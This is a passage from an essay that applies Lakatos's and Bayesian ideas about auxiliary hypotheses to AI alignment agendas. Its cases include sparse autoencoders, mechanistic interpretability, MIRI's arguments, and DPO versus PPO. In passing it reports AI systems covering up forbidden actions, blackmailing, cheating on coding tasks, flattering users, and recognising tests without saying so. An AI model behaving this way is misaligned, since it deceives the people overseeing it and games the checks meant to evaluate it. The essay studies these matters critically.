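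The formula also roughly shows what happens to a theory that needs one rescue after another. Suppose the probability of $T$ starts at 0.6, and the team replaces each failed auxiliary hypothesis with a new one that also has a probability of 0.7. The first failed prediction lowers the probability of $T$ to 0.31, the second to 0.12, and the third to 0.04. Every reply in such a series can be reasonable, which is why Lakatos wanted to judge the series as a whole.

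### When is an ad hoc hypothesis rational?

Gershman starts from Strevens's formula and asks what someone would have to believe for ad hoc rescues to be rational. They would need a strong prior belief in the central idea, and they would need to believe that only a few auxiliary hypotheses are plausible and that each would make the observed result either nearly certain or nearly impossible. They would then rule out the hypotheses that don't fit the result. Any that remain fit it so well that they look tailor-made, even though the person has only discarded the alternatives.

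On this view "ad hoc" is just a label for hypotheses that were improbable beforehand and make the result very probable. How probable they make the result matters more than defenders tend to admit. In the alignment example, a badly implemented method had a 0.8 chance of losing, and the loss left the probability of $T$ at 0.29. If bad tuning had given the method only a 0.3 chance of losing, the loss would have left that probability at 0.16. A defender who blames the tuning should therefore be able to show that such tuning usually does enough damage to lose the comparison.

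People with different auxiliary hypotheses can also disagree more after reading the same evidence. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Afterwards, the supporters favoured it more strongly. Gershman describes later work showing that this response can be consistent with Bayes's theorem if readers suspect researchers of bias, although psychologists usually cite it as irrational. Someone who suspects that critics of SAEs never tune them properly can likewise treat each new negative result as more evidence that the critics are careless.

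Such a person may be consistent and still be wrong, because the suspicion may have no basis. Gershman argues only that resistance to contrary evidence is not in itself a sign of irrationality. He doesn't claim that the Bayesian analysis is the right standard for science. He also concludes that attacking someone's central belief directly rarely works, and that critics do better to "chip away" at the auxiliary hypotheses protecting it. A critic of the imaginary team would get further by testing its claim about tuning than by repeating that the method lost.

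### Who supplies the numbers?

All these answers depend on numbers that somebody chose. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, compares Dorling's calculation to a homework problem in which a Bayesian who already knows that scientists blamed the auxiliary hypothesis looks for probabilities that lead to this answer. If we exchange the roles of $T$ and $H$ throughout, in the priors and in the chances of $E$, the same arithmetic gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.003. (Dorling's own check, in the last row of the table of priors, exchanged only the priors.) The calculation therefore can't show which assignment of blame is correct unless someone first justifies the numbers, and Mayo thinks that justifying them raises the Duhem problem again.

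She doubts several of Dorling's numbers. A prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all its rivals, including ones nobody had thought of. She also sees no way of knowing what odds a nineteenth-century astronomer would have accepted on the size of the moon's acceleration before anyone had discovered it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called the chance of some evidence given only that a theory is false "utterly intractable", because to work it out we would have to predict the future course of science. The figures of 0.9 and 0.02 in the alignment example have the same problem. They summarise what known sceptics expected, but $T$ could be false in a way that no sceptic has imagined.

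Mayo's other main objection is that lacking the grounds to clear an auxiliary hypothesis doesn't give astronomers positive grounds for blaming it. Weak evidence that the earth's rotation was steady enough, which Dorling represents by a probability of 0.6, is a good reason not to blame Newton's theory yet, but it doesn't justify being 99.7% sure that the earth's rotation was at fault. She thinks astronomers needed evidence about tidal friction itself to conclude that.

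Her alternative is to test each auxiliary hypothesis separately and severely, with a check that would very probably have found the fault if it were there. When astronomers tested Einstein's prediction about starlight in 1919, one set of results disagreed with it, and Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. A detailed analysis of the data showed the effects of the distortion, and people with opposite opinions of Einstein could examine that analysis on the same terms. Eddington was known to believe in Einstein's theory, which made supporters of Newton more suspicious of his suggestion, but his enthusiasm was not evidence either way.

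Mayo cites the philosopher Ronald Giere's observation that scientists usually understand their instruments much better than the subject they are investigating. This is probably true of alignment researchers too. Suppose the imaginary team plants known features in artificial data and checks whether its training code recovers them. A good implementation passes this check nine times in ten, and a bad one once in ten. If the sceptics expected the original loss, which left $T$ at 0.29, a pass lowers $T$ to 0.06 and a failure raises it to 0.54. Mayo would not assign a probability to $T$, but the check matters as much to a Bayesian as it does to her. The team can also measure the check's two error rates without knowing anyone's opinion of the central idea.

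In *Error Probabilities in Error*, Howson (1997) defends the Bayesian side and argues that a simple counterexample shows Mayo's rule of inference to be unsound. Bayesians often object that judging a hypothesis by error rates alone ignores how common the fault is. If only one implementation in a thousand were bad, one that failed the team's check would have less than a 1% chance of being bad, because most of the failures would be good ones that failed by chance. Mayo (1997) replies that Howson has not answered her charge about the Duhem problem, which is that a Bayesian reconstruction does not show which hypothesis deserves the blame.

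Each side seems right about a different part of an alignment dispute. A laboratory can count how often its training runs go wrong, so it has a base rate for implementation faults and should use it. Nobody has a comparable record for the central ideas of alignment agendas, which are few, new and mostly unresolved. A prior for $T$ is therefore mainly an opinion, and a defender who relies on a high one gives others little reason to agree.

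*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that a follower of Popper can take account of an auxiliary hypothesis's record without priors, by asking how well it has stood up to tests, and can handle Duhem's problem at least as well as a Bayesian does. Lakatos said that the probabilistic approach had been "degenerating for a long time". Hartmann (2024) considers present-day Bayesianism a progressive programme, but doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos.

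### Agreement without shared priors

People who disagree about $T$ can still agree about how much a result should change their odds on it. In the alignment example, if the sceptics expected the loss, its probability is $0.3\times0.8=0.24$ if $T$ is true and $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.8=0.87$ if $T$ is false. Anyone who accepts these figures should multiply their odds on $T$ by $0.24/0.87$, or about 0.28, whatever those odds were. A win after retuning then multiplies the odds by 7, and another loss divides them by 3.

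| | Prior of $T$ | After the loss | If retuning wins | If retuning loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Undecided | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Sceptic | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The enthusiast and the sceptic still disagree at the end, but the experiments have moved them in the same direction by the same factor. If retuning fails, the enthusiast can reasonably keep working on the method, but should be less confident than before.

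To get this far, the two sides need to agree on how likely the implementation was to be good and how strongly each view predicted each result. The people who hold a view can usually say best what it predicts. Proponents can state how often the method should win if they are right, and sceptics can state how often it would win even if the proponents are wrong, as long as both do so before the experiment. Otherwise a sceptic may claim afterwards to have expected the loss, which makes the failure look like stronger evidence against $T$ than it was. Where the two sides can't agree on a figure, they can try the whole range that either side finds believable, as Dorling did with his priors, and see whether the conclusion changes.

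An enthusiast and a sceptic can also agree to check the implementation. The enthusiast should want the check because it may show that the implementation was at fault rather than the central idea, and the sceptic because it may rule out that excuse. They only need to agree beforehand on which check to run and how often it gives the wrong answer.

None of this helps if they mean different things by $T$. Dorling says that whether an astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.6 or 0.9 depends less on the astronomer than on how much we include in "Newton's theory". Similarly, "SAEs find some of a model's concepts" deserves a much higher prior than "SAEs find the basic units of a model's thought", and the fact that a linear probe outperformed SAEs need not count equally against both claims.

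## What is the hard core of an alignment agenda?

Lakatos allowed scientists to change anything in a programme except its hard core, so we can't apply his test until we know what the hard core is. Suppose a researcher reacts to the DeepMind result by dropping SAEs and looking for a model's concepts another way. If the hard core is that models contain concepts people can learn to read, the researcher has changed the protective belt and is still in the programme. If the hard core is that SAEs find those concepts, the researcher has left the programme.

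Newton's followers could point to a few published laws as their hard core. Alignment researchers seldom write down anything so definite. After an experiment fails, defenders are tempted to say that the failed claim was never central, and critics are tempted to say that the whole agenda depended on it.

### Finding the core

A procedure that avoids some of this trouble has three steps:

1. Collect the agenda's founding statements, with their dates, and list the factual claims in them.
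2. Go through the failures since then and note which claims members kept each time.
3. Ask current members what result would make them leave, and publish the answers before the next experiment.

No single step is reliable on its own. Founding statements are often guesses, and Lakatos noted that a hard core takes shape slowly, by trial and error. The record of failures is circular by itself, because if the hard core is defined as whatever members have kept, no failure can have changed it. Asking members helps avoid this circularity, but people also leave programmes for practical reasons, as the DeepMind team did when it gave SAEs less priority. Members should therefore say separately what would convince them that the central claim is wrong and what would make them work on something else.

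Identifying an agenda's hard core also requires deciding which researchers to ask. For mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what goes on inside a model, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) offers a convenient first group to ask, because its contributors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. If their answers conflict, the field may contain more than one programme.

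### A model from neuroscience

In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) stated a hard core for their own field, which uses artificial neural networks as models of the brain. It holds that the best way to understand the brain's computations is to model them in such networks. Researchers define each network by its architecture (how its units connect), training data, objective and learning rule. The belt contains claims about particular networks, for example that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, is a good model of human vision.

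Critics of the field point out that tiny changes to an image, too small to matter to a person, can make a network misclassify it. Some conclude that these networks are useless as models of human vision. Doerig and colleagues reply that current networks must lack whatever makes human vision robust, and that the failure indicates what to add to the next ones. This reply changes the programme's protective belt but keeps its hard core. By Lakatos's standard, the change will be progressive if the improved networks also predict something new about the brain.

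Doerig and colleagues also exclude from their programme simulations that try to copy every biological detail of a neuron, models in which each number has an obvious meaning, and theories that fit into a few equations. Exclusions like these make a hard core much easier to define, and they can suggest what would count against it. Doerig and colleagues justify their complicated networks partly by the lack of any simpler model that could predict the result without going through all the steps, so finding one would threaten their hard core. More vaguely, they say a hard core should be given up when protecting it has become too cumbersome to be productive.

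An outsider should still repeat the exercise, because Doerig and colleagues work in the field they are judging, and they find it "highly progressive". They also define the field broadly, including most networks that a researcher can use to test a hypothesis about the brain. But they do acknowledge that networks that were better at engineering tasks used to be better at predicting brain activity too, and that this no longer holds for recent designs.

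### Features, circuits and what survived

The best-known founding statement of mechanistic interpretability is *Zoom In*, which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published in 2020. It makes three claims. The first is that features, such as a detector for wheels, are the basic units of a neural network. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, so that detectors for wheels and windows can feed a detector for cars. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

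The history of interpretability in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) is useful for the second step of the procedure. It uses the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea that scientists work within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards, until enough unsolved anomalies build up to cause a crisis. Sharkey thinks interpretability inherited its paradigm from neuroscience and has gone through two "waves", or smaller paradigms, within it.

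In the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers looked for neurons that respond to one recognisable thing. They kept finding polysemantic neurons, which seem to respond to several unrelated things. A famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is then a direction that runs across many neurons. If a layer has $n$ neurons with activations $x$, and the network uses $m$ features,

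$$x\approx\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i,\qquad m>n$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. The second wave began in 2022, and SAEs became its main method for finding the directions. Researchers had given up the idea that each feature has its own neuron, but they still treated features as the basic units.

Later evidence also counted against the idea that each feature is a single direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Day $k$ sits at the angle $2\pi k/7$, so moving two days ahead means turning through $4\pi/7$. A circle needs two dimensions, and a single direction would put the first and last days of the week at opposite ends. Researchers can keep the concept of a feature by letting some features have several dimensions. But Sharkey counts these multidimensional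 features among the second wave's anomalies, because nobody knows a general way to find them or to tell where one ends and the next begins.

Sharkey's other anomalies include the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature, and the way SAE features split into smaller ones when researchers train a larger SAE. The second wave entered a crisis in 2025, and the DeepMind result seemed to Sharkey to be what finally triggered it. Sharkey proposes treating mechanisms as the basic units instead of features. Sharkey's team is developing a method based on this idea, parameter decomposition, which divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. Sharkey admits that the method resolves the anomalies only in theory so far.

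In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives up a different idea, superposition, and thinks it was the wrong explanation. *Zoom In* illustrated superposition with one circuit, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from that combination, and knows of no second published example. The image model behind much of the early work had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, with no change in size or training data, Cammarata finds at least 99% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

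Cammarata also estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main function (counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately). In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figure depends on what counts as one function, as Cammarata says, but the claim behind it is easy to test, because it implies that others should find most neurons interpretable in models Cammarata has not examined. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but returns to the original reasons for doing interpretability, such as anticipating harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that is interpretable on ordinary text may not be interpretable in those situations.

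Sharkey would replace features as the basic units and Cammarata rejects superposition, yet both still expect to reverse-engineer neural networks. Universality also looks dispensable, since researchers could study each model separately, though with more work. The hard core is then roughly the claim that a trained network contains parts that people can identify and understand, and that these parts explain what it does.

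This is probably the hard core. It is much weaker than the claims in *Zoom In*, and someone can keep believing it after any number of methods fail, so the programme's members need to say what would count against it. They could name a date by which known parts should account for a certain share of a model's behaviour, and say how they would measure that share.

### An attack on the core

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott challenged this hard core in AI Frontiers, arguing that nobody has shown that AI reasoning consists of specific processes a person could grasp. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. A usable explanation would therefore have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. They think such a short explanation would leave out the rare cases in which risks often arise. They propose studying models the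 way meteorologists study weather, through large-scale patterns instead of individual molecules.

The argument about size is strong against the hope of understanding a whole model at once, but weaker against explaining one behaviour at a time. The reason a model refused a particular request might fit in a paragraph even if an account of the whole model would fill a library. Someone worried about rare cases can still answer that we don't know beforehand which behaviour to explain.

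Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that seemed promising and then disappointed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. Another group found a neuron in the language model BERT with a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

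These failures are weaker evidence against the hard core than the list suggests, because each method came with its own auxiliary hypotheses. Saliency maps, for instance, do not look for circuits. Still, the hard core should lose some credibility each time it needs a new method. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped to develop, which works with patterns across many neurons.

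Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers similar doubts without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are not giving up on, because the networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because people design the training process but do not write the weights it produces. Potts allows that current approaches may fail and expects researchers to find others that work. This looks just like Lakatos's negative heuristic, since Potts directs the doubt at the methods and away from the hard core.

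Potts also gives examples of interpretability improving models. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus examined what an image classifier had learned and used this to build a better one. Potts counts engineers' informal analyses of how networks behave as interpretability work too. With a definition this wide, the field can hardly fail, because almost any improvement that begins with careful study counts as interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott also define the field widely, which lets them include the failure of saliency maps. Potts recommends judging individual claims instead of dismissing whole areas, and the same caution should apply to defending whole areas.

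Potts concedes that interpretability still has no success story in safety. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit responsible. Potts suggests that the field take up other uses as well. That may be good advice for a science of neural networks, but it would not rescue an alignment agenda whose purpose is safety.

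### Did Anthropic give up the core?

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change that tests these distinctions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's old aim as fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. Over the previous year the team had moved towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to describe what models are doing at other levels of abstraction.

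Some of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". Models can also do more without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only their outputs may miss more. These would be good reasons to change priorities even if researchers were certain to reach a complete explanation eventually. But Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to produce, while translating internal activity into text has gone better.

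Whether this gives up part of the hard core depends on what we put into it. Explaining everything is a goal, and dropping a goal does not make any claim about networks false. The claim that networks contain understandable parts is also unaffected. But it is now less plausible that people can find all those parts with a realistic amount of work. *Zoom In* presented features and circuits as things that people can rigorously study and understand, so the agenda included some claim of this kind from the start. The claim matters a great deal for safety, because parts that nobody can find in time are no use. The team has stopped relying on people finding all the parts, at least for now, though calling this "difficult" does not rule it out.

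One of the newer methods shows how far the work has moved. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model, $V$, to describe an activation $x$ in words and another, $R$, to rebuild the activation from the description. Training makes the reconstruction error small:

$$\|x-R(V(x))\|^2$$

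In this method, the activation has to pass through a piece of text, rather than through a few active features as in an SAE. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to find cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. They checked such findings with other methods because the training does not directly reward accurate descriptions.

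This could become the kind of success that Potts was missing. It would support the claim that people can learn true and useful things from activations, but it would give little support to the claims in *Zoom In*, because the method produces descriptions without dividing the network into features or tracing circuits. A defender who says it vindicates features and circuits would be changing the hard core after the result.

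Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well.

### What did MIRI claim about human values?

Theories of risk have hard cores too, and a 2023 dispute shows how hard it can be to agree on one even after the evidence has arrived. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's researchers should have become more optimistic when GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions and followed the intention behind instructions.

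Barnett argues that MIRI expected two separate difficulties. The first was specifying human values, which means producing an explicit function that can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. The second was making an AI care about what that function favours. Barnett thinks GPT-4 is well on the way to being such a function, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get a reasonable answer. Specifying values therefore looks easier than MIRI had suggested, while making an AI care about them remains an open problem. Barnett does not accuse MIRI of thinking that AI would never understand human values.

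Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it prefers. On this account, the complexity of human values matters because it makes them a small, complicated target for anyone shaping an AI's preferences, however well the AI can describe those values.

Since the dispute is partly about what people said years earlier, we can check the texts. Barnett quotes or describes most of them.

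| Date | Text | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Rob Bensinger's essay on a genie that "knows but doesn't care" | A superintelligence could fully understand our values and still follow the flawed goal its programmers gave it |
| 2016 | A talk by Yudkowsky | A fable about programmers who specify the wrong goal, told to explain why alignment is hard |
| 2016 | Soares's paper on learning values | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task" |
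| 2017 | A talk by Soares | The critical work is mostly in designing a way to learn values and in connecting the system to the result |
| 2017 | MIRI's technical agenda | A system that can figure out the intended goals is not sufficient, because people must also build it to pursue them |

MIRI had distinguished in print between knowing and caring years before GPT-4, so Yudkowsky did not invent his reply to deal with that model. But the same texts also support Barnett, because they treat specifying values as a serious difficulty in its own right, in addition to the problem of making an AI care. The 2017 agenda calls it implausible that anyone could write out people's intentions in machine-readable form, though it suggests that a system might learn them from examples, as it learns to recognise cats.

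The hard core, in Lakatos's sense, seems to be the claim that understanding what we want will not by itself make a very capable AI want it too. GPT-4's answers do not contradict this claim. The difficulty of specifying values belongs in the protective belt, where the evidence went somewhat against MIRI. A MIRI researcher whom Barnett quotes concedes that AI became good at language earlier, relative to its other abilities, than he and Yudkowsky had predicted. Proponents can keep the hard core and still count both points against their predictions.

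People in the discussion disagreed about how much the first one matters. One person objected that asking GPT-4 what is good is no more of a breakthrough than dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and know less about its situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI itself. MIRI's defenders asked how, concretely, good language abilities would make a superintelligence safer. One answer was that people could make systems "think out loud" in text that anyone can read.

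Vojta Kovarik made the most useful comment for the third step of the procedure, because it describes a result that is much easier to check than what an essay from 2013 meant. Kovarik agrees that the problem was never about predicting human preferences. Kovarik said that current models do care about our preferences, and that what matters is whether powerful ones will do so robustly. It would be good news, Kovarik said, to see a language model that nobody could jailbreak even without extra filters on its input and output.

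### A theory about systems that do not exist yet

Two years later Barnett and two colleagues at Mechanize, an AI company, made a broader charge in response to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that current training methods will give AIs strange preferences, and that AIs more powerful than us will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that if a theory predicts nothing about systems weaker than a superintelligence, nobody can test it in time. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares have never made clear predictions before new evidence came in, and have always declared it compatible with their views.

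In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident involving present AI systems that they think fit a theory of "alien drives". These include an Anthropic model resorting to blackmail, another regularly cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things, so the incidents fit a theory of "human drives" better. Neither explanation is impressive, because each side fitted its theory to incidents that had already happened. People have also behaved badly in so many ways that "human drives" could accommodate almost anything. A fair test would be to name a kind of behaviour that only one of the theories predicts, and then look for it.

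Barnett and colleagues are also not quite consistent. They call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also say that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. If the theory does predict this, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. Their complaint makes more sense as a criticism of the theory's defenders, who in their view do not accept such observations as a test.

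Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. They are right that it is weak, but it can't be worth nothing if they also count bad behaviour in their favour. Suppose that in a certain kind of test a model misbehaves 10% of the time if it has alien drives and 2% of the time if it does not. One case of misbehaviour multiplies the odds on alien drives by 5. One case of good behaviour multiplies them by

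$$\frac{0.90}{0.98}\approx 0.92$$

which is hardly noticeable. But twenty independent cases of good behaviour would multiply the odds by about 0.18, more than cancelling one case of misbehaviour. Real tests of the same model are far from independent, so the true effect would be smaller. The two sides could argue about these figures, which would be more productive than arguing about whether the theory is scientific.

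In other replies to the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader said that arguments about future AI have to be logical, because there are good reasons to expect that dangerous behaviour will not appear, or will be easy to counter, until systems are very capable. The same reader complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial. Another reader argued that an AI's preferences would not have to be alien to be dangerous, since a single person with superhuman powers might be a disaster too. If so, "human drives" in an AI are not much comfort, and the hard core never needed the claim that its preferences would be alien.

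The theory's defenders can legitimately appeal to logic, because a theory can be true even if it has no consequences we can observe yet. In that case friendly chatbots are no evidence against it, but the six incidents can't support it either. If its defenders want to use present models as evidence, they should say what those models would do if the theory were wrong.

### Agendas without a hard core

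Some agendas have no central claim that an experiment could count against. "Make AI systems do what people intend" is a goal, which can be worthwhile or hopeless but can't be false. A set of methods such as linear probes is a toolkit, and when one tool fails at a job, its users can switch to another without having to explain away the failure. DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability looks like a mixture of the two. Lakatos's test does not apply to such an agenda as a whole, but we can still ask whether a particular tool did a particular job better than the baseline, and whether people working towards the goal are making progress.

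Doerig and colleagues describe neural networks as a "computational language" for stating theories about the brain. A language can't be refuted, so their programme has a hard core only because they add that understanding the brain requires models of this kind, a claim that might turn out to be wrong.

People can also change what an agenda claims when it gets into trouble. Peng and colleagues may well be right that SAEs are good tools for discovery. But an SAE could be excellent at suggesting why news headlines succeed even if the model that supplied the activations does not use the concepts the SAE finds, so success there would not support the original hope that SAEs would reveal the concepts a model uses.

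## When is "it was badly implemented" a fair defence?

Proponents of an agenda can nearly always defend its hard core by saying that somebody trained or tuned the method badly. In machine learning this is often true, because results can depend heavily on choices unrelated to the central idea.

### Why the defence is often true

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a neural network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), a study of methods that learn by trial and reward, Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two averages looked like the results of two different algorithms, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recounts. None of the papers the team reviewed had used more than five seeds.

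Tuning can matter as much as luck. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared many versions of the generative adversarial network, a kind of image generator. Most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and none consistently beat the original. According to *Mind the (optimality) Gap* (2023), much of the research on these networks had relied on a single seed and tuning by hand, without stating how many settings the researchers tried. Differences in tuning alone may therefore explain why a new method wins or loses a comparison.

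Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a small model with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds each, and tested it on school mathematics. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO. One variant, ORPO, scored about 4 points higher, but Li required stronger evidence because there were 19 comparisons, and five seeds could not provide it. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the variants are useless. Li also found that a bug in widely used software had made runs with different seeds come out identical.

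A variant called SimPO was 11.5 points worse than plain DPO on the small model, yet it came first of five methods on a model with 7 billion parameters. SimPO's defenders could blame the settings for the poor result. SimPO trains a model to make the average log-probability per token (roughly, per word) at least $\gamma/\beta$ higher for the better answer than for the worse one, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are settings. Li lists $\gamma=0.5$ for SimPO and a single $\beta$ of 0.1. If that $\beta$ applied to SimPO too, the target gap was 5, which would make each token of the better answer about 150 times as probable, on average, as each token of the worse one. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which tuned the two methods separately, searched SimPO settings that imply a gap between 0.12 and 0.8. This complaint is specific, and anyone could check it by rerunning SimPO, but the defenders would also have to explain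 why SimPO did so well on the larger model.

Giving every method the same settings can be unfair to some of them. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) concludes that even DPO alone needs separate tuning for each model, dataset and evaluation.

### PPO before and after three repairs

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an older way to train on preferences. Researchers first train a reward model $r$ to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model $\pi$ to make this quantity large on average:

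$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $y$ is the model's answer to the prompt $x$, and the second term penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs. By early 2024 DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks, although OpenAI and Anthropic had used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude.

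Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether academic versions of PPO were missing something. They found three repairs that helped: rescaling the training signal, using much larger batches of answers, and letting the reference model slowly follow the model in training. The table gives the percentage of programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of five attempts.

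| Version | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With rescaling | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| With larger batches too | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| With all three repairs | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Basic PPO made the model much worse than it was before, which is good evidence of a fault regardless of how PPO compares with DPO. With all three repairs, PPO also did better than an improved, multi-round form of DPO, which solved 34.2% of the introductory problems.

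The repairs don't explain all of PPO's lead over DPO. In a dialogue test, basic PPO scored 0.706 against DPO's 0.611, and the repairs raised PPO's score only to 0.718. PPO also didn't help every model. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.0% of the introductory problems before PPO and 29.4% after it.

On a harder set of programming problems, the model solved 15.2% before either method, 22.4% after PPO and none at all after DPO, which left it writing meaningless code. A DPO proponent could say that this, too, looks like a fault in the implementation. Xu and colleagues blame DPO itself, and they give an argument for doing so. Suppose a model can give three answers, and its reference version never gives the third. The training data say only that the first is better than the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of those two answers, the DPO loss is

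$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This is as small as possible whenever $b=0$, even if $a$ is only 0.1 and the model gives the third answer 90% of the time. PPO can't reach this solution, because its penalty for an answer the reference model never gives is infinite.

If the argument is right, DPO should lose more performance than PPO when the training pairs differ from what the model would write itself. Xu and colleagues tested this with a 13-billion-parameter model. Starting from a version closer to the training data raised DPO's average score on programming problems from 0.24% to 12.8%, and PPO's only from 13.8% to 15.1%. This is better evidence against DPO than the score of zero. But Xu and colleagues report only one learning rate for DPO, and Mahadik found that DPO is very sensitive to the learning rate, so poor tuning may still explain part of the gap.

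Later comparisons make PPO's advantage look smaller. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hamish Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by 8%, and using PPO instead of DPO improved them by 2.5%. Li tested a method related to PPO that also learns from the model's own answers. It beat DPO by 8.9 points on the school mathematics problems that the training targeted, but on harder mathematics all five methods Li compared were within 0.54 points of each other. PPO's defenders were right that a bad implementation had made it look worse than it was, but how much better it is than DPO depends on the task.

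### AxBench and the choice of SAE features

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well different methods steer a model towards a concept. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma models, from a public list of labels for SAE features. Each method had to bring a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Another model then graded the answers from 0 to 2 for how well they used the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The overall score was

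$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

or zero if any of the three grades was zero. Wu and colleagues chose the strength of steering separately for each concept, using five instructions, and scored the result on five others.

Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, scored 0.615, and SAEs scored 0.165. A simpler baseline, which steers along the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, scored 0.239. Linear probes, which had beaten SAEs at detecting harmful prompts, scored only 0.098. Wu and colleagues conceded that poor labels partly explained the SAEs' result.

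Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blamed the choice of features. Some features respond to a concept in the input without making the model talk about it. One that fired on the word "primary" made the model repeat "school" when they amplified it. They therefore gave each feature an output score. They amplified the feature while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and checked how likely the model became to say one of the 20 words most closely associated with the feature. If the best-ranked of these words has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the model knows $V$ words, the score is roughly

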